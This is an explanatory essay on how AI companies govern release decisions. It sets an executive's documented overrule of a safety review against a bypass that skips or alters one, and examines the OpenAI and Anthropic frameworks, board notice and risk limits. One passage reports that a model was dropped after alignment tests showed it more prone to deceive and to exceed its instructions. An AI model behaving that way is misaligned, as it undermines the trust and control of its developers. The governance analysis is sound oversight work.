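# Overruling or Bypassing an AI Safety Review: Authority, Records and Board Oversight

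## Overruling a safety review and bypassing one

Companies that build the most capable AI models usually test a new one for dangerous abilities before they release it. Testers might check whether the model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, or break into a well-defended computer network with little human help. An internal group then reads the results, judges whether the planned safeguards are good enough and advises the company's leaders whether to release the model. This assessment is called a safety review, and companies publish their rules for it in a document called a safety framework. Under some frameworks, the chief executive may reject the group's advice and release the model anyway.

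In a hypothetical case, a company's testers find that its finished model discovers exploitable software flaws much faster than its predecessor did. The safety group reads their report and advises a six-week delay so that engineers can build better monitoring. The chief executive reads the advice, disagrees, and explains why in a two-page memo. The chief executive argues that attackers can already buy a rival's model with similar abilities, so six weeks would protect very few people, but also lists what could still go wrong. The board receives a copy of the memo, and the company releases the model without the delay.

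The second case involves the same model and the same Tuesday, but a product manager has filed the release as a minor update. The company doesn't require a review for minor updates, so nobody runs the tests that could have led someone to advise delay.

The two releases look identical to the public but are very different inside the company. After the chief executive's memo, the directors know what risk the company is running, who chose to run it and why, and they can still withdraw the model. After the product manager's filing, no one in the company knows there was anything to decide. The chief executive's decision is an overrule, in which an authorised decision-maker goes ahead against the safety group's advice after a completed review. The product manager's release is a bypass, which avoids a required review. A company can bypass a review by skipping it, cutting it short, altering its findings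 or misstating whether it applies.

### Who does what before a release

The work starts with testers, who measure what the model can do and how well its safeguards hold up. Most are employees, but outsiders have begun to join them. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes a pilot in which Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire evaluate models and safeguards from inside the company. It can be hard to tell from outside the company who is doing the testing. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) recounts a dispute in which the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its catastrophic-risk team in July, and OpenAI replied that the team still exists.

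The safety group uses the testers' reports to judge how dangerous the model's abilities are, and then how much danger remains once the safeguards are in place, which is called the residual risk. At OpenAI this group is the Safety Advisory Group, which OpenAI (2025) describes as a cross-functional body that evaluates risks and mitigations and makes recommendations to leadership.

Residual risk is almost never zero, so somebody has to decide whether to accept it. Risk acceptance is a named person's decision to proceed with a stated residual risk. In government computing, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American standards agency, calls this person the *authorizing official*, someone with the authority to formally assume responsibility for running an information system at an acceptable level of risk. NIST defines *Acceptable Risk* as residual risk that falls within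 the organisation's defined risk appetite and tolerance.

Both "named" and "stated" matter in that definition. If a committee lets a release go ahead without anyone deciding, no one has accepted the risk. If a chief executive writes only that the company is "comfortable with the risks", nobody can later tell which risks were meant. The idea is also harder to apply to AI. An organisation's own appetite for risk is a reasonable standard when the organisation bears most of the loss, but the harms that AI companies' frameworks cover would fall mostly on other people.

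The company's written rules determine who accepts the risk. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives this decision to the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, and lets the board reverse it. In a board review, directors examine an executive's decision and have the power to reverse it. At OpenAI, this is done by the Safety and Security Committee, which is part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the business.

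Companies often act on what safety tests show, so the question of overruling a review does not arise. In September 2026, OpenAI dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did badly on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that the model was more prone than earlier models to deceive and to exceed its instructions.

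### COSO's management override and management intervention

Accountants already have terms for managers setting rules aside. The terms come from COSO, the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission, a private American body sponsored by five associations of accountants, auditors and finance executives. COSO publishes a framework for internal control, which covers the policies and procedures a company uses to control its operations, reporting and legal compliance. KPMG's *Internal control over financial reporting* (2025) calls it the predominant framework in practice.

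COSO distinguishes two ways in which managers depart from prescribed procedures. In management override, they set a procedure aside for an illegitimate purpose, either for personal gain or to make the organisation's finances or compliance look better. An example is issuing false sales invoices to raise the company's value before a share offering. In management intervention, they set a procedure aside for a legitimate purpose, to deal with an unusual event that the procedure might handle badly. Companies need to allow for management intervention because, as COSO puts it, "no process can be designed to anticipate every risk and every condition". Managers who intervene generally do so openly, under a policy or with disclosure to the right people, while those who override usually leave no documentation and intend to conceal what they did.

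COSO's terms "management override" and "management intervention" do not correspond directly to bypassing and overruling an AI safety review. Both terms describe a departure from procedure, and an overrule is not one. If the rules give the final decision to the chief executive, a chief executive who rejects the safety group's advice is following them. The terms are easy to confuse with an overrule because COSO's glossary uses the word "overruling" to define both.

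A bypass does depart from procedure, and it could fall under either of COSO's terms. If the product manager misfiled the release to earn a bonus for shipping on time, that is management override. If the version already in use is giving out dangerous instructions, and an engineer releases a repaired model overnight and tells the safety group in the morning, COSO would probably call that management intervention. It is still a bypass, because a required review did not happen.

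COSO's distinction depends on intent, which makes it hard to apply to a real file. People who act for a bad purpose rarely write it down, so an investigator has to infer the motive from dates, signatures, drafts and messages. Openness is decent evidence of good faith, but a self-interested executive can write a good memo and a conscientious one can forget to write any, which is why COSO hedges with "generally" and "usually".

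In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed several departures from its own safety policy (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished one round of evaluations three days past the three-month interval, and some of its tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. The disclosure shows both the value of openness and its limits. Nothing about it looks like concealment, but the company itself judged that the lapses posed minimal risk.

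### Four questions for any case

What people did is easier to establish than why they did it. Four questions about conduct sort most cases:

1. Was the required review completed and left unaltered?
2. Did the written rules give this person the decision?
3. Did that person receive the advice and answer it in writing?
4. Could someone with the power to reverse the decision learn of it in time?

If the answer to the first question is no, the release is a bypass, even if everyone involved meant well. If the answer to the second is no, the release is a breach of the rules. For example, a head of sales who reads a completed review and ships the model against its advice hasn't bypassed the review, but doesn't have the authority to overrule it.

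If the answer to the first two questions is yes, a release against advice counts as an overrule. Whether the overrule is legitimate depends on the remaining questions. The third requires a reply because a signature on a cover sheet does not prove that anyone read the review attached to it. A reply that addresses the group's objection comes much closer to proving it, though how much such a record should contain is a separate matter.

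The fourth question concerns both power and timing. A company that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off after release, so a board that hears about the decision a day later may still be in time. If the company publishes the model's weights, the numerical parameters that anyone can then download and copy, notice is useful only before the release. Notice also doesn't give a board or trust the power to act. Since April 2026 Anthropic has had to brief its Long-Term Benefit Trust regularly, and the trust can request an outside review of the company's risk reports. This helps the trust learn of a bad decision, but the right to request a review doesn't let it reverse a release.

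### Hard cases

A shortened review is a bypass if the company left out testing that the rules required. If the rules list certain tests and the company runs only half of them, the release bypasses review, even if the chief executive receives a report with the right title. If the rules let the safety group decide how much testing is enough, and the group freely settles for less, the review is complete.

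The case is harder when the group asks for more tests and the chief executive refuses. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* treats the group's request for deeper study as a recommendation, so a refusal would be an overrule, provided that the compulsory tests were done. The framework also lets leadership decide without the group's participation, so that the group cannot "filibuster" a release. This is sensible, because reviewers could otherwise block a model forever by never finishing. But the review is still unfinished if leadership decides without it. A chief executive who used the clause before the group had given its advice would pass the second question but fail the third, because there would be no advice to answer.

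**A release reclassified as out of scope.** A release outside a framework's scope needs no review, so it matters who decides what is in scope. OpenAI gives doubtful cases to the Safety Advisory Group for a final determination. A product team that settled a doubtful case by itself would therefore fail the second question, even if its decision was correct. OpenAI's rules cover an incremental update if it brings an unexpectedly significant increase in capability, but the company may need to test the update to discover the increase. Better drafting can't fully remove this circularity, and an honest mistake about scope is quite possible. Such a mistake is still a bypass because the required review did not take place, but the people responsible deserve different treatment from those who knew the release was in scope.

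**If a rule changed just before the decision,** the release can pass all four questions on paper, because the rules now require only the smaller review. The timing alone proves little, since rules written for weaker models do need revising as models get stronger. In August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting its framework as its models approached or reached the "critical" thresholds in it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI had already promised in the 2025 version to update the framework before any model reached that level.

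A better test is to ask the four questions twice, once under the old rule and once under the new one. If the release fails under the old rule and passes under the new one, the change of rule was the real decision. That change then needs the same things as an overrule, namely advice from the safety group, written reasons and notice to the board. Outsiders can run this test only if the company keeps its old rules public. Anthropic publishes a dated list of versions, several with the changes marked. The list shows that in May 2025 an amended footnote took more kinds of insider threat out of the scope of a security standard, a revision the company called minor.

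**Reviewers pressed to soften their advice.** This is the hardest case to detect because the file contains a complete review with favourable advice and no record of an overrule, since nobody disagreed. It still fails the first question if someone altered the findings.

Executives are entitled to argue with reviewers, and reviewers sometimes change their minds because the argument was good. An investigator can tell whether reviewers were persuaded or afraid only from earlier drafts, the reasons given for each change and the reviewers' own accounts. The structure of the group matters too. At OpenAI, leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms and decides whether to reappoint them. In the open letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom the company had dismissed, wrote that the handling of their dismissals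 had made former colleagues afraid to speak. Their letter is evidence about the conditions in which reviewers work, but they have a grievance, and the letter falls far short of proving that anyone softened a finding.

An overrule can be fully documented and still be reckless. Suppose the review is complete, the chief executive has the authority to overrule it, the memo answers every objection, and the board has a copy. The answer to all four questions is yes, even if the chief executive is accepting a serious chance of mass casualties to get ahead of a competitor by a week.

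The decision may well be legitimate, but it is not wise. A decision is legitimate if the right people made it through the right process, and wise if it was a good one on the evidence available at the time. Neither guarantees the other, and a model whose review was bypassed may turn out to be harmless. The 2012 draft of COSO's *Internal Control—Integrated Framework* acknowledges a similar limit, stating that internal control "cannot prevent bad judgments or decisions".

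A procedural test can catch a reckless decision in one case, when the rules limit the risk that anyone may accept. A chief executive who knowingly exceeds that limit fails the second question, because the rules give no one the authority to do so. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, the company does not deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels unless further mitigations sufficiently reduce it. The limit's effect depends on who judges whether the model is under it. If the chief executive who wants to release the model makes that judgment, the board is the only remaining check, and the directors have to judge the reasoning in the memo as well as confirm that the memo exists.

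## Why an executive might have the final say

A company could prevent overrules by giving its safety group a veto over releases. The chief executive would then have to fix or shelve any model the group objected to. A proposal in Fortune (2022) would let an AI committee veto any AI project and require the committee's head to sign off on each one, as a commercial bank's chief risk officer does. A company might have several reasons to choose a weaker check and ask its safety group only for advice.

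### The case for advice without a veto

If one executive decides whether to release a system, the board knows whom to hold responsible, whereas if the chief executive and the safety group must both agree, each can blame the other when the release goes wrong. In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, Jonas Schuett (2022) advises against splitting ultimate responsibility for AI risk between two or more executives, because that can dilute it. But a chief executive could be responsible for releases without having the power to overrule the safety group, just as a factory manager is responsible for the factory's output but cannot waive the fire code.

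A better argument is that reviewers see risks more readily than benefits. A safety group's job is to look for danger, and people are much more likely to blame it for missing a harm than for holding back a useful model. Its test results also don't show the benefits of releasing a model, such as helping engineers fix software flaws. A group with a veto would therefore probably block too many releases.

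Reviewers may also be looking at one danger at a time. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) found that companies' safety frameworks tend to judge risks individually and often don't explain how to combine them. Some established methods allow an organisation to accept a new risk if it has achieved an equal or larger reduction elsewhere. A specialist in biological weapons is badly placed to weigh a small rise in biological risk against better defences for hospital computers. That comparison takes a wider view than most reviewers have, though a chief executive wouldn't necessarily make it well.

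Reviewers may focus narrowly on problems partly because they have no power to decide anything. The *Responsible AI Governance Framework*, a guide on the Indian government's AI portal, says that a committee with binding powers can become a barrier to adopting AI. It says an advisory committee can become a "talking shop" that finds problems rather than solutions, because executives still have to act.

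Rules also fail in cases that nobody foresaw, which is why COSO leaves room for management intervention. If an urgent repair to a dangerous model failed one required test, releasing it would probably still be safer than waiting. A group required to veto any model that failed the test would block it anyway. Rigid rules are even worse when risk estimates are poor. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, point out that there is little data from past AI incidents, so estimates rest mostly on modelling and expert judgement. They conclude that risk estimates should inform decisions but not determine them until the estimates become reliable.

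Finally, reviewers with a veto can stall a release by not answering, which is the "filibuster" that OpenAI's framework tries to prevent. IMD, a Swiss business school, says no business can give a veto to an advisory board made up largely of outsiders. That objection is weaker when the safety group is made up of employees. A deadline for the group's answer would prevent most stalling without removing the veto.

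### The case for a veto or a fixed limit

The main argument for a veto is that the person who decides is also under the most pressure to release. Delay costs revenue and may let a rival overtake the company. Schuett (2023) argues in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that because a pause would be extremely costly, the people involved have strong incentives to conclude that the safeguards are adequate. They might then comply with their safety framework only superficially.

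Reviewers face the same pressure. In his 2022 article, Schuett describes a common criticism of risk management in other industries, that the staff who monitor risk are often too close to the people who make the profits and come to share their attitudes. The danger is greater if the chief executive appoints the reviewers, because their advice may then reflect what the chief executive wants to hear. A veto alone doesn't solve this, since reviewers who fear for their jobs are unlikely to use it. They would also need protection, such as appointment by the board or fixed terms that an executive can't cut short.

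NASA faced a similar problem after it lost the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. The shuttle programme had both a schedule to meet and the authority to waive its own technical requirements. In a transcript published by SpaceRef, the accident investigators said they wanted the programme to keep flying the shuttle while another body controlled the requirements, so that the programme "is not deciding its own margins to operate". A NASA presentation, *Technical Authority Process*, states that "an individual cannot grade his or her own work". An AI company could divide the work in the same way, with the chief executive choosing when and how to release a model and somebody without a launch date to meet deciding whether it was safe enough.

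The outsiders who would suffer most of the harm also have no say in the decision. NASA's policy is to obtain consent from an authorised official who represents the people exposed to potential harm. Koessler and colleagues note that AI companies would struggle to copy this policy, because they sell their services worldwide and the harm could occur anywhere. Neither a chief executive nor a safety group can consent on behalf of everyone, which is a reason for someone other than the company to set a limit on risk.

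Companies already write conditional rules for themselves, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as "if-then commitments". These trigger specific responses when a model reaches a predefined level of capability. Koessler and colleagues argue that setting a limit early helps because companies have strong incentives to decide in hindsight that whatever risk they have found is acceptable.

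But a fixed limit gives people a reason to lower the risk estimate. If a 1% chance of disaster would stop a release, someone will look for reasons to write 0.9%, and the estimation methods are imprecise enough that outsiders may not be able to tell. Koessler and colleagues suggest bringing in outside assessors or splitting the estimate into parts. One assessor might estimate how much a model helps an attacker plan a biological weapon, and another how much it helps the attacker acquire the materials. No single assessor could then easily steer the total.

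### When an overrule pays

An example with invented figures shows when it makes sense to release a model despite a reviewer's objection. Suppose a company has 1,000 candidate models, of which 100 are unsafe. In a full review, the reviewer objects to 80% of the unsafe models (80) and 20% of the safe ones (180), for a total of 260. A model that the reviewer objects to therefore has an 80/260, or about 31%, chance of being unsafe.

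So more than two-thirds of the objections are false alarms, even though the review judges four out of five models correctly. This happens because safe models are much more common than unsafe ones.

Whether to release the model anyway depends on the benefit of releasing a safe model, B, and the loss from releasing an unsafe one, L. Not releasing counts as zero. Releasing all 260 models would gain 180B and lose 80L, so it is worthwhile only if L is less than 2.25B. With no review, releasing all 1,000 models would gain 900B and lose 100L, so it would be worthwhile only if L were less than 9B. The table gives the same calculation for each situation, including a shortened review.

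| What the chief executive has | Unsafe models | Safe models | Chance of danger | Release pays if the loss is under |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 100 | 900 | 10% | 9 times the benefit |
| Objection from a full review | 80 | 180 | 31% | 2.25 times |
| No objection from a full review | 20 | 720 | 2.7% | 36 times |
| No objection from a shortened review | 60 | 720 | 7.7% | 12 times |

If the loss is less than 2.25 times the benefit, the chief executive should release the model even after fully accepting the objection. For example, if the loss is 1.5 times the benefit, vetoing all 260 models would avoid losses of 120B but give up benefits of 180B, where B is the benefit of one model.

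If the loss from releasing an unsafe model is between 2.25 and 9 times the benefit of releasing a safe one, release is worthwhile without a review but not after an objection. For example, if the loss is five times the benefit, release is worthwhile only when the chance of danger is below one in six, or about 17%, and the objection puts it at 31%. To justify overruling the objection, a chief executive who accepts these figures needs information that the reviewers lacked. Engineers might run a further test that 90% of safe models pass but only 30% of unsafe ones. If the test's mistakes are unrelated to the review's, 162 of the 180 safe models that drew an objection would pass, along with 24 of the 80 unsafe ones. A model that passed would have about a 13% chance of being dangerous, which is low enough to justify release.

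The chief executive can record this kind of information by stating what the test was, how the model did and why the reviewers hadn't taken it into account. Writing only that reviewers are too cautious adds nothing, because the calculation already includes their false alarms. If the multiple is above 9, the new evidence has to be even stronger, because release wouldn't have been worthwhile even before the objection.

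The last row of the table shows what happens if a product team cuts the testing short, so that the review catches only 40% of unsafe models while still objecting to 20% of safe ones. The review now lets through 60 unsafe models instead of 20, and the chance of danger when nobody objects rises from 2.7% to 7.7%. If the loss is 20 times the benefit, releasing the models that passed the full review gains 320B overall, but releasing those that passed the shortened one loses 480B. The chief executive sees a report with no objections in both cases, so one who didn't know about the shortcut would follow the advice and make the wrong decision. In this respect a bypass can do more damage than a poor overrule, because the directors can't correct for a weakness they don't know about.

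The calculation treats L and B as known, but much of the disagreement in a real case would be about values, such as how much weight to give a human life or how cautious to be when the evidence is thin. Two people could agree on the 31% and still disagree about the release without either making a mistake. The calculation also averages over many releases, which makes little sense for irreversible harm, because later releases can't make up for helping to cause a pandemic.

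It also assumes that the chief executive cares about the whole loss. Suppose the loss is five times the benefit, but the company would collect all of the benefit and bear only a fifth of the loss. The company's loss would then equal its benefit. That ratio of 1 is well under the limit of 2.25, so a self-interested executive would release the model after every objection.

### Between advice and a veto

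When an executive gains from a release, the company could also require a signature from someone who doesn't. Another executive with the same bonus would add little. If the head of the safety group must sign, that person in effect has a veto, which again raises the worry about divided responsibility. The two could instead sign different statements, with the head of safety vouching for the risk estimate and the chief executive for the judgement that the release is worth the risk. If they couldn't agree, the board could decide. European banking guidance addresses a similar problem by asking any bank that gives its head of risk a veto to set out the veto's scope, how it can be appealed and how the board is involved.

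Extra checks can also make people less careful. In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) warn that other teams might assess risks less thoroughly if they came to rely on the board's work.

The same paper raises the possibility that an ethics board could "veto or at least delay" a deployment. A delay is most useful when the company can learn something in the meantime. In the example above, with a loss of five times the benefit, releasing all 260 models at once would lose 220B, and refusing them all would gain nothing. Waiting for the further test and releasing only the models that passed would gain 42B. The delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the benefit of each safe model released by less than about a quarter.

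Even with no further test planned, a delay would give the board time to intervene, though it wouldn't lower the chance of danger. Time to intervene matters most when the company is about to do something it can't undo, such as publishing a model's weights. A fixed-length delay also avoids the filibuster problem, because the executive gets the decision back when it ends.

**A duty to give reasons** leaves the decision with the executive but makes it easier to challenge. Ziosi and colleagues describe this duty as standard practice in risk management, where organisations have to record the results of a risk assessment and review them at the appropriate level. In safety-critical fields, they often also have to show that they couldn't reasonably have reduced the risk further before going ahead.

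Psychologists have run experiments on whether people judge better when they must justify themselves. Even if they don't, giving reasons is useful because it commits the person who gives them. When judges explain a decision, lawyers can infer how later cases should be decided, though they can infer little from vague reasons. Written reasons would similarly commit the chief executive who argued that attackers could already buy a rival's model. Koessler and colleagues identify a problem with that argument. If each company counts its competitors' expected systems as part of the existing risk, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. Once the argument is in writing, a director can ask whether the rival could send its own board the same memo, and whether the company would accept the argument again next year.

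The most demanding version of this duty is a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe to deploy in a particular setting. Ziosi and colleagues caution that safety cases can't rule out unknown risks and may create a false sense of safety. Engineers developed safety cases for mature technologies, where people know much more about what can go wrong.

**Limits that nobody in the company may waive** are the strictest of these arrangements, but they can still leave an executive some discretion. Koessler and colleagues write that many industries use two limits. Above the upper limit, the risk is unacceptable. Between the two, the organisation must reduce the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly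 acceptable below one in a million. Managers can use their judgement between those figures but can't accept a risk above the upper one.

A numerical limit on risk is probably the best answer to the arguments on both sides, because it leaves room for judgement in ordinary cases and removes it in the worst ones. Such a limit is hard to apply to AI, because a limit of one in 10,000 is of little use if nobody can tell a risk of one in 1,000 from one in 100,000. A company can also change a limit it set itself. Ziosi and colleagues point out that in American aviation the Federal Aviation Administration, rather than the companies, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents.

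Until the estimates improve, Koessler and colleagues suggest requiring a company to notify its board or a regulator if a release's estimated risk exceeds a limit. The board or regulator might have the power to veto the release, or might have to approve it first. The chief executive would still decide on most releases, but someone else could stop the most dangerous ones.

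## What AI companies' own rules allow

A safety framework is good evidence of who may overrule a safety review, because the company uses it to grant that permission, but it is much weaker evidence of what people at the company do. Outsiders know that Anthropic finished a round of evaluations three days late only because Anthropic admitted it. Gaps in a framework are also hard to interpret, because a chief executive may answer every objection in writing even though no published rule requires it, and a company may follow internal procedures it never publishes.

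### Who has the last word

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of three companies' early policies, found that all three companies said they intended to explore oversight by boards or third parties, which falls short of setting it up.

The frameworks that other large developers published in 2025 mostly left the final decision with executives. Microsoft gave it to the executive officers in charge of its AI governance programme, or their delegates, who would receive a recommendation on the grounds that the model's benefits outweighed its residual risk. At Meta, a leadership team could approve a model, ask for more tests or require more safeguards. Amazon's senior leaders would review the evidence on safeguards before deciding whether to launch. xAI planned to name "risk owners" whose job was to reduce particular risks rather than to decide on releases.

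Google DeepMind's framework of the same year came closer to a veto. If a model had reached one of the company's critical capability levels, a corporate governance body had to find the safety case adequate before general release. The strength of this check depends on who sits on the body, and it adds little if the executives who want the release hold a majority of its votes.

Under the version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in May 2025, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision together. Before deploying a model, they had to share their decision and the reviewers' feedback with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Directors would therefore have seen a reviewer's objection before the release if the reviewer had included it in the feedback. In February 2026, Anthropic reorganised the policy around Risk Reports, which explain how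 a model's abilities, the threats it might pose and the company's safeguards fit together. The policy had reached version 3.4 by July.

OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* explicitly allows the company's leadership, meaning the chief executive or a delegate, to "approve or reject" the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations. The first version, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published in December 2023, gave the same people the same power, calling them the "default decision-maker". The two versions differ more in the limits on that power and in who finds out when leadership uses it.

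### Whether the limits bind the chief executive

The 2023 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework seems to have set a limit that nobody could waive. OpenAI scored each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical, and could deploy a model only if it scored medium or lower with safeguards in place.

But leadership also had the final decision on the scores. The chair of the Safety Advisory Group would send leadership a case with proposed next steps, such as changing a model's score. In one of the two worked examples in OpenAI's framework, the group accepts evidence that a new model has reached high risk in persuasion. The chief executive couldn't release a model with a high score, but could apparently decide that the score wasn't high. Neither example shows this happening, because in both leadership agrees with the group and the board lets the decision stand.

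The 2025 version replaced the scores with a judgement about safeguards. A model that reaches the "High" capability threshold must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before OpenAI deploys it. OpenAI said its earlier method, which reran the capability tests on a model with its safeguards switched on, was flawed. That may well be right, but people can more easily disagree about whether a model meets the new standard.

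Suppose the Safety Advisory Group finds the safeguards insufficient but the chief executive thinks they are sufficient. If the group's finding is binding, the rule forbids the release. If it is only advice, the chief executive can reject it, judge the safeguards sufficient, and approve the release without breaking the rule.

The second reading fits the text better. Under the framework, all of the group's recommendations go to leadership for a final decision. The framework makes the group responsible for the "final determination" on one matter, whether a doubtful release is in scope, and it could have used the same wording for safeguards but doesn't.

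The limit still has some effect on the second reading, because leadership may accept residual risk only after concluding that the safeguards have reduced it enough. A chief executive can write that the group is wrong and the safeguards are sufficient, but breaks the rule by writing that the group is right and releasing the model anyway.

If OpenAI wants to relax its safeguards because a rival has released a dangerous model without comparable protection, it must meet stricter conditions. It must rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing its safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

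These conditions may be easy to avoid. The chief executive in the earlier example argued that attackers could already buy a rival's model. If the company lowers its requirements for this reason, it has to tell the public. But the framework also lets the Safety Advisory Group consider other companies' models when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. A chief executive could use the same argument to reject the group's judgement, claiming that the safeguards meet the existing requirement. The duty to tell the public would then seem not to apply, even though the risk would be the same.

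### The "filibuster" clause

So that the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) cannot "filibuster", both versions of the framework let leadership make decisions "without the SAG's participation". Whether this authorises what would otherwise be a bypass depends on which parts of the review the framework lets leadership skip.

Under the 2025 rules, OpenAI's staff run automated tests on every model in scope and send the group a Capabilities Report with the results. If the model needs safeguards against severe harm, they also compile a Safeguards Report, which lists how the model could cause such harm, the evidence that the safeguards work and the remaining risk. The group then studies the reports and makes its recommendation.

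The clause covers only the group's participation. It does not excuse the company from running the tests or writing up the results, so a release without them would still be a bypass.

It is less clear whether leadership has to consult the group at all. On a narrow reading, leadership may go ahead if the group has received the reports but won't answer. The word "filibuster" supports this, since people can stall a decision only after someone has put it to them. The framework also describes leadership's decisions as "informed by" the group's recommendations, which suggests that the group will normally make some.

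Read broadly, the clause lets leadership leave the group out. OpenAI attached no conditions that would prevent this. Leadership doesn't have to send the reports to the group, wait for it to miss a deadline or declare an emergency. Emergencies already have a separate fast track, in which the group handles a report urgently.

OpenAI probably intended the narrow reading, because the wide one would make much of the rest of the procedure optional. But a chief executive could reasonably defend the wide reading from the text. Under it, releasing a fully tested model without showing the group the results wouldn't break any rule. It also wouldn't count as overruling the group, because the group would have given no advice to reject. The directors would see the decision but couldn't tell whether the company's own experts would have objected.

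The clause also prevents filibusters, which OpenAI's other rules had mostly prevented already. A divided group can't deadlock, because its chair makes any final decision the group needs. Leadership appoints the chair and expects the role to rotate. The group could therefore filibuster only if its chair refused to decide, and leadership could presumably then appoint another one.

Using the clause could also leave a gap in the records. In 2025 OpenAI promised to document the reports made to the group and the group's decision and reasoning. If the group takes no part, it has no decision or reasoning to document, and it may have received no reports. The 2023 version covered this case better because OpenAI promised that "reports and decisions" would be on record and visible to the board, which would presumably have included a decision by leadership alone.

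### What the board receives

In 2023 OpenAI promised that its directors would receive "appropriate documentation" without having to ask for it. They would also get a monthly report from the Preparedness team, which ran the evaluations and forecast new risks, although the board, leadership or the group's chair could change how often it came. When the chair sent a case to leadership for a decision, the board would get it too, with the chair's proposed next steps and the reasons for them.

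The last of these matters most when a chief executive overrules the advice, because directors would have seen the advice at about the same time as the chief executive. They could then have noticed for themselves if the chief executive didn't follow it.

The 2025 version contains none of these promises to inform directors. It keeps, almost word for word, another sentence from 2023 that gave directors "visibility into processes" and let them review decisions and require reports. These rights now belong to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which OpenAI announced in May 2024 to oversee major model releases. The full board can still reverse a decision.

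Suppose the Safety Advisory Group recommends a delay on Monday, the chief executive rejects the recommendation on Tuesday and the company releases the model on Thursday. Under the 2023 rules, the directors should have received the group's case on Monday, but under the 2025 rules, a committee member might have to ask about the recommendation before the release on Thursday, without knowing about the disagreement.

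OpenAI's framework doesn't define "visibility." The word could mean that committee members get a briefing before every launch, that they can open the same files as the Safety Advisory Group, or that they see one slide a quarter. An outsider therefore can't tell whether the directors now learn less than they did in 2023 or whether OpenAI just stopped promising to tell them as much.

The board also lost some smaller protections. Under the 2023 rules, leadership was to consult the board when appointing members of the Safety Advisory Group, and the board could request an independent audit of the evaluations. The 2025 rules say that leadership appoints the members and don't mention consulting the board. They provide for outside testing if OpenAI decides that a release warrants it and a suitable tester is available. Directors could probably still get an audit through their general right to require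 information, but the rules no longer mention that option.

OpenAI made a similar change for its employees. In 2023 it promised to make reports and decisions visible within the company, with some redactions. Since 2025, employees have been able to request a summary of the test results and of the group's recommendation, subject to limits for highly sensitive information. An engineer could still discover an overrule this way, for example by reading that the group had recommended delaying a model that was already on sale. OpenAI's policy lets employees raise concerns about how the company implements the framework as well as about outright violations.

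The dispute over whether OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team shows that a change of wording can matter. Constantin says nobody disputes that senior staff in existing teams are responsible for areas such as biological risk and cybersecurity. OpenAI said its research leaders in these areas report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

If OpenAI did disband the team, it would have broken the 2023 rules, which gave the team specific duties, including the monthly report to the board. The 2025 rules would have allowed it because they don't assign the work to a particular team. The new arrangement may work well, but a director who wants a single account of a model's dangers can no longer cite a published rule requiring one.

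### Whether leadership must explain itself

The Safety Advisory Group has to give reasons for its recommendations, but the 2025 framework does not require leadership to give reasons for its decisions, or the chief executive to record why a recommendation was wrong.

For major deployments, OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for the decision and any other decisive context. It can redact or summarise what it publishes to protect safety or its intellectual property.

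But a company can explain a release without mentioning that anyone opposed it. Suppose the group recommends a delay because the monitoring system misses one attack in five. The chief executive releases the model anyway, and the company publishes a statement that refusals, monitoring and identity checks together make the risk low enough. The statement gives the company's reasoning, as the rule requires, but readers don't learn that the group recommended a delay or why the company finds one missed attack in five acceptable.

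In September 2026 OpenAI published its reasons for thinking that the safeguards on its Astra model were sufficient for release, but it didn't say what the group had advised or who made the decision. The omission doesn't suggest an overrule, since the company would have no obvious reason to mention advice that everybody had followed. But OpenAI could have published the same announcement after an overrule, so published reasons are a poor way to detect one.

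OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* goes further by requiring the company to document why a model's risks are acceptable. This justification must include the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which it might stop being true. OpenAI (2026) published the framework on May 28 to explain how its practices meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union, and described the *Preparedness Framework* as still the foundation of its approach.

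This last requirement lets other people check the decision later. If a chief executive accepts a risk on the assumption that attackers can't get around a filter, the justification should state that a way around the filter would undermine it. If somebody finds one, a director can cite the justification and ask why the model is still available. For models under the European rules, OpenAI also promises to update its report on a model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the risks has been materially undermined. For its most capable models, it will decide at least every six months whether an update is due.

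The *Frontier Governance Framework* also covers smaller disasters, including the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The *Preparedness Framework* counts harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. An attack that killed 200 people would fall well short of that threshold, so a chief executive might have to justify accepting such a risk in writing under the *Frontier Governance Framework* but not under the *Preparedness Framework*.

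Recommendations from the Safety Advisory Group and outside experts are supposed to inform the justification, "as available and appropriate", but the justification doesn't have to reply to the group. A chief executive could consider an objection and write a justification that never mentions it. The phrase "as available" may also allow a justification when the group has made no recommendation, which would be consistent with the filibuster clause.

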